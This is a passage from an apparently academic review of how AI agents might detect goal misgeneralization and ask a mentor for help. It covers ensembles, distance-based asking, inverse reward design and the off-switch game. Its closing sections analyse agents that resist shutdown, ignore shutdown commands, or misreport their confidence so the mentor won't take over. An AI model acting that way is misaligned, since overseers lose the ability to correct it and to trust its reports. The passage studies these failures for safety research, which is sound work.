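Finally, the theorem doesn't rule out the mentor causing $E$. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads earns 1 and tails only ½. Whatever the value of $\beta$, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, which is the reason for preferring it to an agent that merely imitates the mentor. Let $E$ be the moment when an observer becomes 99% sure that the choices aren't coming from a fair coin. With the mentor alone, $E$ would probably never happen. With the agent, $E$ is certain to happen, yet by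 the theorem, for $\beta$ near 1, the agent will almost surely not be the one to cause it. So the choice that finally convinces the observer must nearly always be one of the mentor's own tosses. The agent can create a situation in which an ordinary action by the mentor causes $E$, so a mentor who is safe in familiar situations may not be safe when working with the agent.

### Keeping every hypothesis that fits

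In their paper on goal misgeneralization, Shah and colleagues suggest a more practical version of the same idea. Designers could represent all the functions that do well on the training data, for example with an ensemble, instead of training one network and hoping that it learned the intended goal. The system would then defer to humans wherever those functions disagree. Besides the computation required, Shah and colleagues worry that a system that acts only when every function agrees may be too cautious, and that one that averages over the functions depends heavily on the prior.

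Both problems arise at the ledge. An agent that averages values the wall at $0.6\times1+0.4\times0.1=0.64$ and the coin at 0.46, so it goes to the wall. If the prior weights were swapped, it would go to the coin. No observation has favoured either model, so the prior alone determines the choice. Raising $\beta$ towards 1 removes this dependence by requiring near-unanimity, but then the agent has to ask about nearly everything. Designers can choose how much of each problem to accept by setting $\beta$, but no setting avoids both.

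*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) had already studied learners whose hypotheses must agree before they answer. The learner receives inputs one at a time and must either answer accurately or say "I don't know", in which case it sees the correct output. A single inaccurate answer counts as failure, and the probability of failure must be small. The number of "I don't know" answers must also stay below a fixed limit, even if an adversary picks the inputs.

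One of their examples shows how a learner that simply adopts a good guess can stay wrong forever. An agent repeatedly chooses between three paths. The cost of each stretch is a weighted sum of three known features, but the agent doesn't know the weights. It tries the middle path first, at a total cost of 13. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 fit every cost it has seen and give a cost of 14 for both of the other paths, so an agent that adopts them stays on the middle path. The top path actually costs 12, but the agent never discovers this because its guess fits all the data it will collect on the middle path. A learner that checks which costs follow from the data would notice that part of the top path's cost doesn't, because the relevant feature has never varied separately from the others.

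This learner then assumes that the unknown cost is zero, which encourages it to try the top path. Cohen and Hutter's agent assumes the worst about what it doesn't know and leaves such experiments to the mentor. An optimistic agent learns faster when a bad choice loses only a few points, but optimism is dangerous when some choices are irreversible.

Li, Littman and Walsh give a simple method for a finite set of hypotheses and noise-free answers. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the data so far. If they all agree on the current input, it gives that answer, and otherwise it says "I don't know" and is told the correct answer. Each answer it is told eliminates at least one hypothesis, so with $n$ hypotheses the learner asks at most $n-1$ times. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) credits El-Yaniv and Wiener with proving that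 predicting only when all the remaining classifiers agree is the optimal strategy.

This method handles the ledge better than random draws do when it is applied to the question "what would the mentor do here?" The agent doesn't ask on the approach, where both models of the mentor predict "run right". At the ledge the models disagree, so the agent always asks, and one answer rules out the false model. This works only because there are just two hypotheses, one of them is true, and the mentor never acts at random. With infinitely many hypotheses, the limit of $n-1$ is useless, and some surviving hypothesis will disagree with the others in almost any situation.

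Even with a finite set of hypotheses, a learner that acts only when they all agree can need a very large number of requests for help. Suppose a rule says "yes" only when certain switches out of $n$ are all on, and the learner has to work out which ones matter. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can guess "no" when in doubt and will be wrong at most $n+1$ times, while one that may never be wrong can need on the order of $2^{n/2}$ requests. For 40 switches, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million requests. This example quantifies Shah and colleagues' worry about caution. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* notes that allowing a few mistakes reduces the number of requests for some sets of hypotheses. That helps little if one of the mistakes could be catastrophic.

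### Do neural ensembles keep the rival goal?

In practice the list of hypotheses is usually an ensemble, which contains the rival goal only if at least one training run found it. If 5% of runs produce a coin-seeker, an ensemble of ten networks will contain none about 60% of the time, and an ensemble needs 59 networks for a 95% chance of containing at least one. With $\beta$ above 0.95, Cohen and Hutter's agent would never drop a model whose weight was 0.05.

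The odds are much worse when one solution is far easier to learn. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested this on artificial data. One feature separated the classes imperfectly with a single straight cut, while others were more reliable but needed several cuts. Every independently trained network relied on the simple feature alone. They all got the same examples wrong, so combining them didn't help. This is a harder case for ensembles than the coin game, because the features the networks ignored were more reliable than the one they used. When several features were equally simple, different networks relied on different ones, and the ensemble improved. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents fit the same pattern, since their preferences varied most between seeds when either of two colour grids would do.

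In the coloured-digit experiment from *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, the three members of each ensemble disagreed almost completely. This result is more hopeful, but only as a sign that an ensemble will detect very unfamiliar inputs. The test images were zeros, a digit that none of the networks had trained on, so no answer was correct under any rule about shape. The disagreement is therefore not evidence that one member had learned to go by colour and another by shape, which an ensemble would need in order to keep two goals.

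More recently, *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found very little disagreement between ensemble members in another kind of network, which processes data in the form of nodes and links. In classification tasks, the uncertainty that came from disagreement rarely exceeded 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The members continued to agree when the inputs shifted and their errors grew, which is when a request for help would have been useful.

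Different parameters also don't guarantee different behaviour. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) trained small add-on modules (adapters) to help a large network predict brain activity. Across 15 random seeds, the changes that training made to the weights were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.026, but the resulting changes in the predictions had a correlation of 0.934. Adding more seeds to the ensemble stopped helping at about 12 members, whereas adding a member with a different underlying network still improved it. Predicting brain activity is very different from learning goals, but the result suggests that comparing parameters is a poor way to judge an ensemble's variety.

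*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence on language models. Disagreement among an ensemble's members can reveal only the errors they don't share. Across several families of models, disagreement about the next word or character shrank as the models grew, in proportion to $N^{-\gamma}$ for a model with $N$ parameters, with $\gamma$ between about 0.08 and 0.20. Ten times as many parameters therefore reduced it by between 17% and 37%. The shared errors shrank faster still, so in larger models disagreement accounted for more of the avoidable error and was a better guide to where the models were wrong.

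Training each ensemble member separately takes a lot of compute. A method that takes less is to train one model part of the way and then continue it several times with the data in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that this greatly reduces the variety among members. According to their fitted formula, members that share the first half of training disagree about 63% less than independent runs, and members that share the first 90% disagree about 82% less. Ensembles of adapters on a shared, late-stage model had two to four times less disagreement still.

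This matters because teams usually build language-model agents by adapting an existing base model, so the members of an ensemble made from one base share most of their training. They could still end up with different goals if an agent acquires its goal mostly in later training and the copies separate just before that stage. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured predictions of text, not goals, so their results do not rule this out. They also found that disagreement could be several times higher on specialised material, such as chess games and mathematical proofs, than on ordinary text. Disagreement within an ensemble may therefore be a better sign of an unfamiliar subject than of a familiar situation in which two goals would lead to different actions.

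None of these studies tested whether an ensemble of agents would ask for help when the coin was misplaced. The follow-up experiment that Plaut describes did, but the ensemble failed. The failure is hard to interpret because it could be due to either a badly chosen threshold or the lack of a rival goal in the ensemble.

Related work on *active learning* studies systems that choose which examples a human should label, usually those they are least certain about. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) explains how a misleading cue undermines this rule. A classifier that has learned to recognise waterbirds by the water behind them will be confident, and wrong, about a waterbird on land, so it never requests the label that would correct it. Instead, it requests labels for images from which it learns little. The paper adds that unlabelled images can't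 be used to identify which feature is misleading, because the bird and the background are equally useful for describing them.

Besides the images, their remedy uses the source of each one, such as a camera or a hospital. It averages the classifier's uncertainty over all the images from each source and requests labels from the most uncertain sources. On a version of the coloured digits where one source in four reversed the usual link between colour and label, the best variant needed about 106 labels to reach 70% accuracy on the group of images with the lowest accuracy. Choosing the most uncertain images one by one took about 736, and choosing at random never reached 60%. Asking when uncertain was therefore much better than choosing at random in this test, despite the argument against it.

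The classifier's uncertainty thus contained some signal of the problem, but it was too noisy to use on individual images. The advantage shrank as the researchers mixed the two kinds of image within each source, because an image's source then became a weaker clue to its content. The uncertainty scores came from one network run repeatedly with random parts switched off, and they measured average uncertainty within each run, so they provide little evidence about ensembles of separately trained networks.

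## Asking when a situation is unlike those the mentor has handled

An agent can have a reason to ask for help without keeping a list of rival goals. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) designed an agent that compares its situation with earlier ones in which a mentor chose the action it is about to take. If no earlier situation is similar enough, it asks the mentor for help. They avoided the kind of Bayesian inference Cohen and Hutter use because it is hard to compute in complex environments.

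### Small risks that add up

On each of $T$ time steps, the agent sees an input of $n$ numbers and either acts alone or asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do. The payoff $\mu_t(x,y)$ is the probability that action $y$ on input $x$ avoids catastrophe (irreparable harm), given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs over all steps is the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in real life people can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

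As the number of steps $T$ grows, the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe should approach the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help should fall to zero. The first requirement is much stricter than the usual one in learning theory, that the average loss per step should approach zero. An agent with a one in a thousand risk of catastrophe on each step has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 steps.

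The agent can learn about new inputs only if the mentor's choices carry over from similar ones. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalization. Let $\pi^m(x)$ be the mentor's action on input $x$. Then for some constant $L$ and all inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

Copying what the mentor did on $x'$ changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe on $x$ by at most $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$.

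This is not enough by itself. Suppose inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe. With $L=1$, the wrong action can carry an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. An agent that takes a million steps and asks 1,000 times has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It will be wrong about 450,000 times, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, even though the mentor is perfectly safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe. An agent can do better only if the mentor's policy follows some learnable pattern across sections.

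### A confident agent can still have to ask

The algorithm combines a standard learning method with a check on distance. Plaut and colleagues give a later version in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

1. The learning method keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following, and uses the weights to propose an action.
2. The agent searches its record of past requests for the nearest situation in which the mentor chose that same action.
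3. If the distance is more than a threshold $\varepsilon$, the agent asks, does what the mentor would do, and adds the situation and the answer to its record.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

On every step, the agent also has a small fixed probability of consulting the mentor to update the weights. An update multiplies the weight of each policy that disagreed with the mentor by $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37, and then rescales all the weights.

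The check counts only the mentor's recorded choices and ignores the agent's confidence. Even if all the weight were on policies that run right, the agent would still have to ask at a ledge far from every recorded situation in which the mentor ran right. The check also ignores the agent's own experience. A novelty detector fitted to a million levels that the agent played alone would treat anything resembling those levels as normal, but this check would not.

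The algorithm must also match the agent's proposed action to the mentor's. Suppose the agent asks for help at a ledge with a coin on it, the mentor jumps, and the agent later reaches an identical ledge while its learning method still proposes running. An ordinary novelty detector that had added the first ledge to its data would classify the second as familiar, and the agent would run past the coin. The algorithm here records that the mentor jumped, which doesn't make running familiar, so the agent asks again. It stops asking there once the learning method proposes jumping.

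How long that takes depends on the starting weights. If a wall-seeking policy starts at 0.9 and a coin-seeking one at 0.1, three updates at such ledges raise the coin-seeking policy's weight to about 0.69. Updates on ordinary levels leave the ratio of the two weights unchanged.

### What the theorems guarantee

The guarantees require the mentor's policy to belong to a class of policies that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn. A class qualifies if it has a finite VC dimension, which limits how many inputs its policies can label in every possible combination, and the inputs are not too concentrated in any small region. It also qualifies if it has a finite Littlestone dimension. This limit is stricter, but the guarantees then hold even if an adversary picks the inputs one by one.

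The proof bounds the number of mistakes and the cost of each. The learning method limits how often the agent's action differs from the mentor's. The distance check limits the cost of each difference to $L\varepsilon$, since the mentor took the same action within a distance of $\varepsilon$. With the threshold that Plaut and colleagues choose, $\varepsilon=T^{-1/(n+1)}$, and leaving out logarithms and constants other than $L$, the total extra risk is at most about

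$$\underbrace{T^{\frac{1}{2n+2}}}_{\text{mistakes}}\times\underbrace{L\,T^{-\frac{1}{n+1}}}_{\text{cost of each}}=L\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+2}}$$

The agent makes more mistakes over a longer run, but the risk each one adds shrinks faster than the number of mistakes grows. For inputs described by a single number and a run of 100 million steps, the formula gives about 100 mistakes, each adding at most $L/10{,}000$ to the risk, for a total of at most about $L/100$. The agent asks for help on roughly 1% of steps.

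That rate gets much worse as each input contains more numbers, because covering a space with more dimensions takes many more examples. For inputs of $n$ numbers each, the number of requests over $T$ steps grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. With ten numbers per input, the same calculation has the agent asking on 43% of steps.

So far the agent and the mentor have been compared on the same inputs, which ignores the possibility that a mistake leads to a worse state. The later paper removes this restriction. The agent and the mentor start in the same state and then act separately, without resets, and regret is the difference between their expected total rewards. If one action leads to high reward forever and the other to none, an agent that picks the wrong one on its first step keeps losing reward for the rest of the run. Local generalization now requires that copying the mentor's action from a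 similar state give similar probabilities of reaching each new state.

The same algorithm works here. Plaut and colleagues split the regret into a part due to ending up in worse states than the mentor and a part due to choosing worse actions in those states. If the total extra risk over the run is at most $\delta$, the first part is at most $\delta$ per step, or $T\delta$ over $T$ steps. Since $\delta$ shrinks as $T$ grows, the average regret per step falls to zero, and so does the rate of asking. They know of no earlier proof of this for an agent with infinitely many possible states and no way to undo its mistakes. The mentor need not be optimal, but the agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor.

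### The moved coin at three distances

Whether this agent would ask about a misplaced coin depends on how it measures distance. Suppose a simplified CoinRun screen has 64 by 64 greyscale pixels, each valued from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the coin is a white square of 4 by 4 pixels on a black background. On a familiar screen, the coin is beside the wall and the mentor runs right. The new screen is identical except that the coin is on a ledge, ten tiles to the left and three higher, and the mentor jumps.

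Moving the coin changes 32 pixels by 1 each, so the distance between the screens is $\sqrt{32}\approx5.7$. Lightening the familiar screen's background by 0.1 changes 4,080 pixels and gives a larger distance, 6.4. Two other ways of describing the screen give very different results.

| What the distance compares | Coin moved to the ledge | Background slightly lighter |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 5.7 | 6.4 |
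| Positions of objects, in tiles | 10.4 | 0 |
| Features that leave out the coin | 0 | Depends on the features |

With pixels, the agent ignores the lighting at a threshold of 6.5 but also runs past the coin. At a threshold of 5, it asks about both.

The constant $L$ has the same problem. Suppose running past the coin is certain to be fatal and jumping is safe. The two payoffs differ by 1, so local generalization requires $L\ge1/5.7$, or about 0.18. But $0.18\times6.4$ is more than 1, so with this $L$ the assumption would hold even if copying the mentor's usual action on the lighter screen were certain to be fatal. The assumption therefore gives the agent no information about that screen. The theorem still holds, but the agent has to ask about nearly everything. With 4,096 numbers per input, the formula has the agent asking on 99.8% of steps after 100 million steps, and the rate would not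 fall to a half until the number of steps had 2,467 digits.

If the agent compares object positions, the moved coin is 10.4 tiles away and the lighting makes no difference, so the agent asks in the right place with any threshold below 10.4. The designers only need to suspect that object positions might matter, even if they don't know that the coin is the goal. This is a much weaker requirement than listing the possible goals. However, the agent will also ask about every crate or enemy that appears somewhere new.

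If the features leave out the coin, as those of Trinh and colleagues' agent apparently did, the distance between the two screens is zero. No value of $L$ satisfies $1\le L\times0$, so the assumption is false and the theorem doesn't apply. After seeing the mentor run right once on the familiar screen, an agent using this distance would run past the coin on the other screen. The guarantee holds only if whoever chooses the distance has allowed for the possibility that the coin matters.

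### Can a suitable distance be found?

Plaut and colleagues defend the assumption of local generalization. They argue that applying what one has learned to similar cases seems fundamental to intelligence, and that psychologists and education researchers have studied it extensively. The assumption also has a technical justification, because without it an agent that rarely asks for help can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor's policy is as simple as "take action 1 inside a certain interval and action 0 outside it".

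They also point out that the $n$ numbers can encode the situation in any way. In their example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, a distance based on size alone violates the assumption, but a better encoding would place the two spots far apart. The agent only needs to know how far its situation is from the nearest relevant one in its record, not the encoding or the value of $L$.

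This shows that a suitable encoding can exist. One could simply add the mentor's action to the description of each situation, with a large weight, so that situations that call for different actions are always far apart. But anyone who could compute that distance would already know what the mentor would do. Likewise, placing the 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots far apart requires at least suspecting that something changes between them. Access to the distances alone is therefore a bigger assumption than it sounds. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs perfect distances, and they compare this to needing a perfect novelty detector, which nobody has.

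In his research agenda, Plaut asks whether standard novelty detectors in effect compute similarity in some suitable space. If so, the theorems would give some support to using them as triggers for asking for help. The failure of Deep SVDD detectors in CoinRun is discouraging, but those experiments didn't test this algorithm. Deep SVDD scores a screen by its distance from a single centre, so two very different screens can get the same score, and it ignores which action the mentor chose. A fairer test would record the mentor's choices and look up the nearest one with the same action, using several encodings of the screen.

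Near misses are also difficult, because two cars that pass within inches of each other are in almost the same situation as two that collide, yet only the collision is irreparable. Plaut expects any smoothness assumption of this kind to work poorly in such cases. They are common in games like CoinRun, where jumping one step too late lands the agent in the pit.

### When there is no mentor to ask

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) uses distance in a setting where nobody is available to help. The agent has a trained policy, and on each step it either follows that policy or abstains. If it abstains, it earns zero and doesn't learn what the policy would have earned. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount.

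The origin represents a completely familiar situation, where the trained policy is known to earn a positive reward. An input's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. The reward for following the policy can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so large losses can occur only far from the origin.

The agent abstains whenever an input is more than about $\ln T$ from the origin. It divides the region inside that radius into small cubes and follows its policy in each one until the rewards there show that doing so is harmful. In a run of a million steps, $\ln T$ is about 14, so a single trial can lose at most about $14L$. If inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution and the agent knows $L$ and the amount of noise in the rewards, its average regret per step, relative to always making the better of the two choices, falls to zero.

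An agent in this setting needs some caution. Liaw and Plaut show that an agent that always follows its policy on the first step can have infinite expected regret if very distant inputs are common enough. But caution can't help if every input is far away, because the agent then has no safe way to find out whether its policy works. In that case, no algorithm can guarantee that the average regret falls to zero.

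An agent like this could learn to stop running past misplaced coins if its distance measure put those screens in different cubes from the ordinary ones. It would first have to run past some coins and receive poor rewards, so this works only if the early mistakes are tolerable. Afterwards it would abstain at such ledges, which avoids further losses but doesn't collect the coin, whereas a mentor could have shown it how to make the jump.

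## Treating the given reward as evidence of what the designer meant

A designer who writes a reward function usually has particular situations in mind. If an agent knows which situations those are, it can work out what the reward leaves unspecified in others, and so where it should ask, without needing a measure of distance. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues developed this idea in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) for rewards that designers had got wrong or left incomplete. In goal misgeneralization the reward is correct, but much of the reasoning still applies, because in both cases several goals would have produced the same behaviour in training.

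### A reward written for a world without lava

In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. Her training maps contain only grass, dirt and targets, and she never thinks about lava, so her reward function doesn't penalise it. On a new map with lava in the way, a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through it.

Inverse reward design treats the reward as something Alice chose because it worked on her maps. Describe a route by its features $\phi$, such as the number of grass squares it crosses, and let its reward be the weighted sum $w^{\top}\phi$. Alice wrote the weights $\tilde w$, but what she really wants corresponds to the weights $w^*$. Let $\tilde\phi(\tilde w)$ be the average features of the routes a robot would take on the training maps if it followed $\tilde w$. The model of Alice is then

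$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi(\tilde w)\big)$$

She is more likely to write a reward function the better the resulting behaviour would be on her maps, by her real standards. The number $\beta$ says how good she is at this. Bayes' theorem turns the model round:

$$P(w^*\mid\tilde w)\propto\frac{\exp\!\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi(\tilde w)\big)}{\sum_{w'}\exp\!\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi(w')\big)}\,P(w^*)$$

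The sum covers every reward function she might have written.

No route on the training maps crosses lava, so the lava count is zero whatever reward Alice writes. The formula multiplies the lava weight by zero in the numerator and in every term of the sum, so the posterior for that weight is the same as the prior. The robot does learn about grass, because some of the rewards Alice could have written would have sent it across the grass.

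The agent also learns nothing from the given reward about a feature that never varies. If every possible route crosses exactly one bridge, a bridge weight of $b$ multiplies the numerator and each term of the denominator's sum by the same factor, $e^{\beta b}$, which cancels.

The extra information here is the set of situations Alice had in mind. Without it, a robot can't tell whether she gave lava zero weight because it is harmless or because she didn't think about it. Plaut gives a similar example of a coffee-making robot that trained only on uncluttered worktops and then finds a vase in its way. Its training doesn't settle whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral.

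### Features that always came together

The coin was present and varied in the training levels, but it was always beside the wall. Let $c$ be the weight on touching the coin and $v$ the weight on reaching the wall. In a simplified ordinary level, a run either does both and earns $c+v$, or does neither and earns nothing. The likelihood therefore depends only on the sum. Weights of 1 and 0 fit as well as 0 and 1, or 2 and −1, so the posterior keeps the prior's split of that sum between coin and wall. Inverse reward design therefore does cover this case, at least in theory.

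Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested inverse reward design on a robot with two terrain sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, one sensor classified lava as grass and the other classified it as the target. A robot that took the reward literally could head for the lava if its reward relied on the second sensor. With inverse reward design, the robot considered it equally likely that the designer meant a reward based on the first sensor, and it tended to go to a target that both sensors recognised.

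That robot had an option that was good under both hypotheses. At the ledge, no option is good under both, so caution alone doesn't determine which to choose. The same is true for Cohen and Hutter's agent with its two world-models.

The method also needs both features to be in the agent's feature set. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that it can't be expected to work unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward. If the feature set leaves out the coin, the agent has no weight $c$ to be uncertain about.

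Even though CoinRun's code rewards the coin, inverse reward design treats the wall as an equally plausible goal unless the prior favours one of them, because rewarding the wall would have produced the same behaviour. An agent that could read the code would do better to believe it. A trained network can't read the code and has only received rewards that fit both goals, so this is the right amount of uncertainty for it to have.

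### Planning for the worst plausible reward

An agent that maximises its average reward under the posterior behaves exactly as if the average weights were certain, which wastes the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead drew a sample of weights $w_i$ from the posterior and looked for the route with the best worst case. Their preferred version takes the worst case separately for each square $s$ on the route $\xi$:

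$$\xi^*=\arg\max_{\xi}\sum_{s\in\xi}\min_i\, w_i^{\top}\phi(s)$$

Taking the worst case for each square separately can be safer than taking one worst case for the whole route. Suppose the sample contains two sets of weights, one that gives lava −1 and dirt +1, and another that gives lava +1 and dirt 0. A route over one lava square and three dirt squares scores 2 under the first set and 1 under the second, while a route over four dirt squares scores 4 and 0. If the robot compares the worst cases of whole routes, it picks the lava route (1 against 0). If it instead adds up the worst case for each square, the lava route scores −1 and the dirt route scores 0, so it stays on the dirt.

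Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to a feature can change which route looks safest. If the starting square has zero reward under all the weights, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. Setting the reward for the average training features to zero makes it favour familiar routes instead, and this worked best in the paper's tests.

In the main experiment, 5% of each test map was lava, and the researchers measured how often the robot entered it. When the features identified each terrain directly, inverse reward design reliably kept the robot out. The researchers then removed the lava indicator and gave the robot 50 numbers per square, whose distribution depended on the terrain. The robot avoided lava about as well when the written reward was a linear function of those numbers. It did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square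 as grass, dirt or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target before the robot evaluated the square.

Lava was always bad in these tests, so a robot that avoided everything unfamiliar would have scored perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be an important remedy.

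*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) added such questions. In its example, Alice's flight-booking agent correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight in training, so she doesn't notice that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. Knowing that the $7 flight was best doesn't reveal how she feels about flying overnight. Alice is therefore asked to choose between two reward functions, one that would pick a $6 overnight flight and another that would pick an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is the best available, but her choice of the second reveals the missing preference. With simulated designers, as few as five small questions led to better choices in new environments than inverse reward design alone. Real designers might not answer according to the formula that the method assumes, as the simulated ones did.

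Questions about ordinary levels can't show whether the designer meant the coin or the wall, so the designer has to consider a new level. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) choose the new environment that should reduce the uncertainty most and ask the designer for a reward function that works there. If the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the wall, a level with the coin on a ledge could provide up to 0.47 bits of information. In a simplified driving task, their method improved the car's behaviour in held-out environments more quickly. The method works best when the candidate environments include everything the car will meet later.

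*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate reward function for each training environment, which can make the task easier. The robot then combines these functions using the same model of the designer.

### Why an uncertain agent would want to ask

An agent that knows where it is uncertain still needs a reason to involve a human. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that uncertainty about the goal can provide one. In the game, a robot can take an action, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth zero. If it waits, a human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but only the human knows what the action is worth.

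Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected value of $0.6\times1-0.4\times2=-0.2$, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the human allows the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth $0.6\times1+0.4\times0=0.6$, more than either alternative.

More generally, let $U$ be the action's unknown value. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

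$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

The robot's expected gain from letting the human decide is the value of the information in the human's decision. If the human is rational, this gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

An agent that is certain the action is worth +1 expects the human to agree. It expects 1 whether it asks or not, so any cost of asking tips it towards acting. The same happens if the human sometimes makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but a flat error rate of 10% is enough to show the effect:

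| What the agent believes about the action | Value of acting | Value of asking, human never errs | Value of asking, human errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 with probability 0.6, otherwise −2 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.46 |
| +1 with probability 0.98, otherwise −2 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Certainly +1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

In the middle row, the agent should ask a human who never errs if the penalty for asking is less than 0.04, but it shouldn't ask the fallible human at all. Ignoring people is sometimes right. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But an agent that is certain makes the same calculation whether it is right or wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes, using a different model, that if the human is not fully rational, the robot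 will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

Designers can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible, because an agent with no idea what people want is of little use. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* gives the example of a household robot that asks permission before it picks up each mug. When questions burden people, the best agent will sometimes act without asking. Whether that is safe depends on how well its uncertainty matches its actual chance of being wrong.

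### Uncertainty that leaves out the mistake

An agent can be uncertain about its goal and still see no reason to ask for help. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs such a case. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the broader framework behind the off-switch game, an agent tries to maximise a human's reward while learning what that reward is. Carey's agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. There is also a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the agent's reward function, so that the agent values the risky action at either 2 or 54.

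The faulty agent is still uncertain which of the two values is right and can still learn from the human. But it prefers the risky action either way, so nothing the human says changes its choice. The 5% chance that the agent is faulty and the risky action is disastrous contributes −2.5 to the expected result, which outweighs all that the human can gain in the other cases combined. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty agent has no reason to obey it. Forcing the agent to obey raises the expected result to 0.9, but only if the agent can't avoid the situations in which the command works.

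A CoinRun agent that is unsure whether the wall is worth 5 points or 10 would be in the same position, because that uncertainty would not change what it does at the ledge.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that even an agent that starts out suitably uncertain about its goal has nothing more to gain from deferring once it has learned all it can about that goal. It then averages over its remaining uncertainty and acts as though it had a fixed goal. This is harmless if the evidence has led it to the intended goal, but if the prior excluded that goal or the evidence couldn't single it out, the agent stops deferring while it is still wrong. An agent that foresees this may resist being switched off now so that it can finish learning and act on what it has learned.

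Some proposals for making agents accept shutdown don't rely on uncertainty. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites one by Thornley, in which an agent has incomplete preferences and is neutral between trajectories of different lengths. This might remove a reason to resist shutdown, but wouldn't by itself give the agent a reason to ask which goal is right.

### Would an agent with the wrong goal admit to being unsure?

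The agent in the bottom row of the table mistakenly thinks the human wants what it wants. Suppose instead that an agent values the wall at 1 and the coin at 0, and knows its mentor would take it to the coin. It expects 1 from acting alone and 0 from asking. If the mentor takes over whenever the agent reports low confidence, the agent does best by reporting high confidence. So an agent with a settled wrong goal may have a motive to misreport its uncertainty, as well as no motive to ask.

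Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably do this. He replies that he intends asking for help to be part of training, not a way to catch such agents after deployment. During training, designers would make the agent uncertain about its true objective, which would give it a reason to ask.

This is a fair answer to the objection as stated. An agent that is still unsure whether it should want the coin or the wall gains by asking, so it has no reason to hide its doubt. But it is difficult to train such an agent. If real networks behave like the idealised mixture of policies that Barzdukas and colleagues analysed, ordinary reward training could settle the agent on the wrong goal while it is supposed to remain uncertain.

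Plaut cites the algorithm he and his colleagues designed as a concrete example of his approach. But that algorithm asks because a fixed rule, its distance check, requires it to, whatever the agent believes about its goal. It therefore doesn't show that training can make an agent want to ask. Inverse reward design is closer to what the reply describes, because the uncertainty is about the reward itself and is present from the start. However, its designers supplied the possible rewards by hand, as weighted sums of features in a small grid world.

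The CoinRun experiments don't test the reply either, because Trinh and colleagues added their triggers to an agent that had finished training. The experiments also don't show misreporting, as there is no evidence that the agent had any notion of a mentor to deceive. The agent wasn't being dishonest when it failed to ask in time, so ruling out misreporting would not have fixed the problem.

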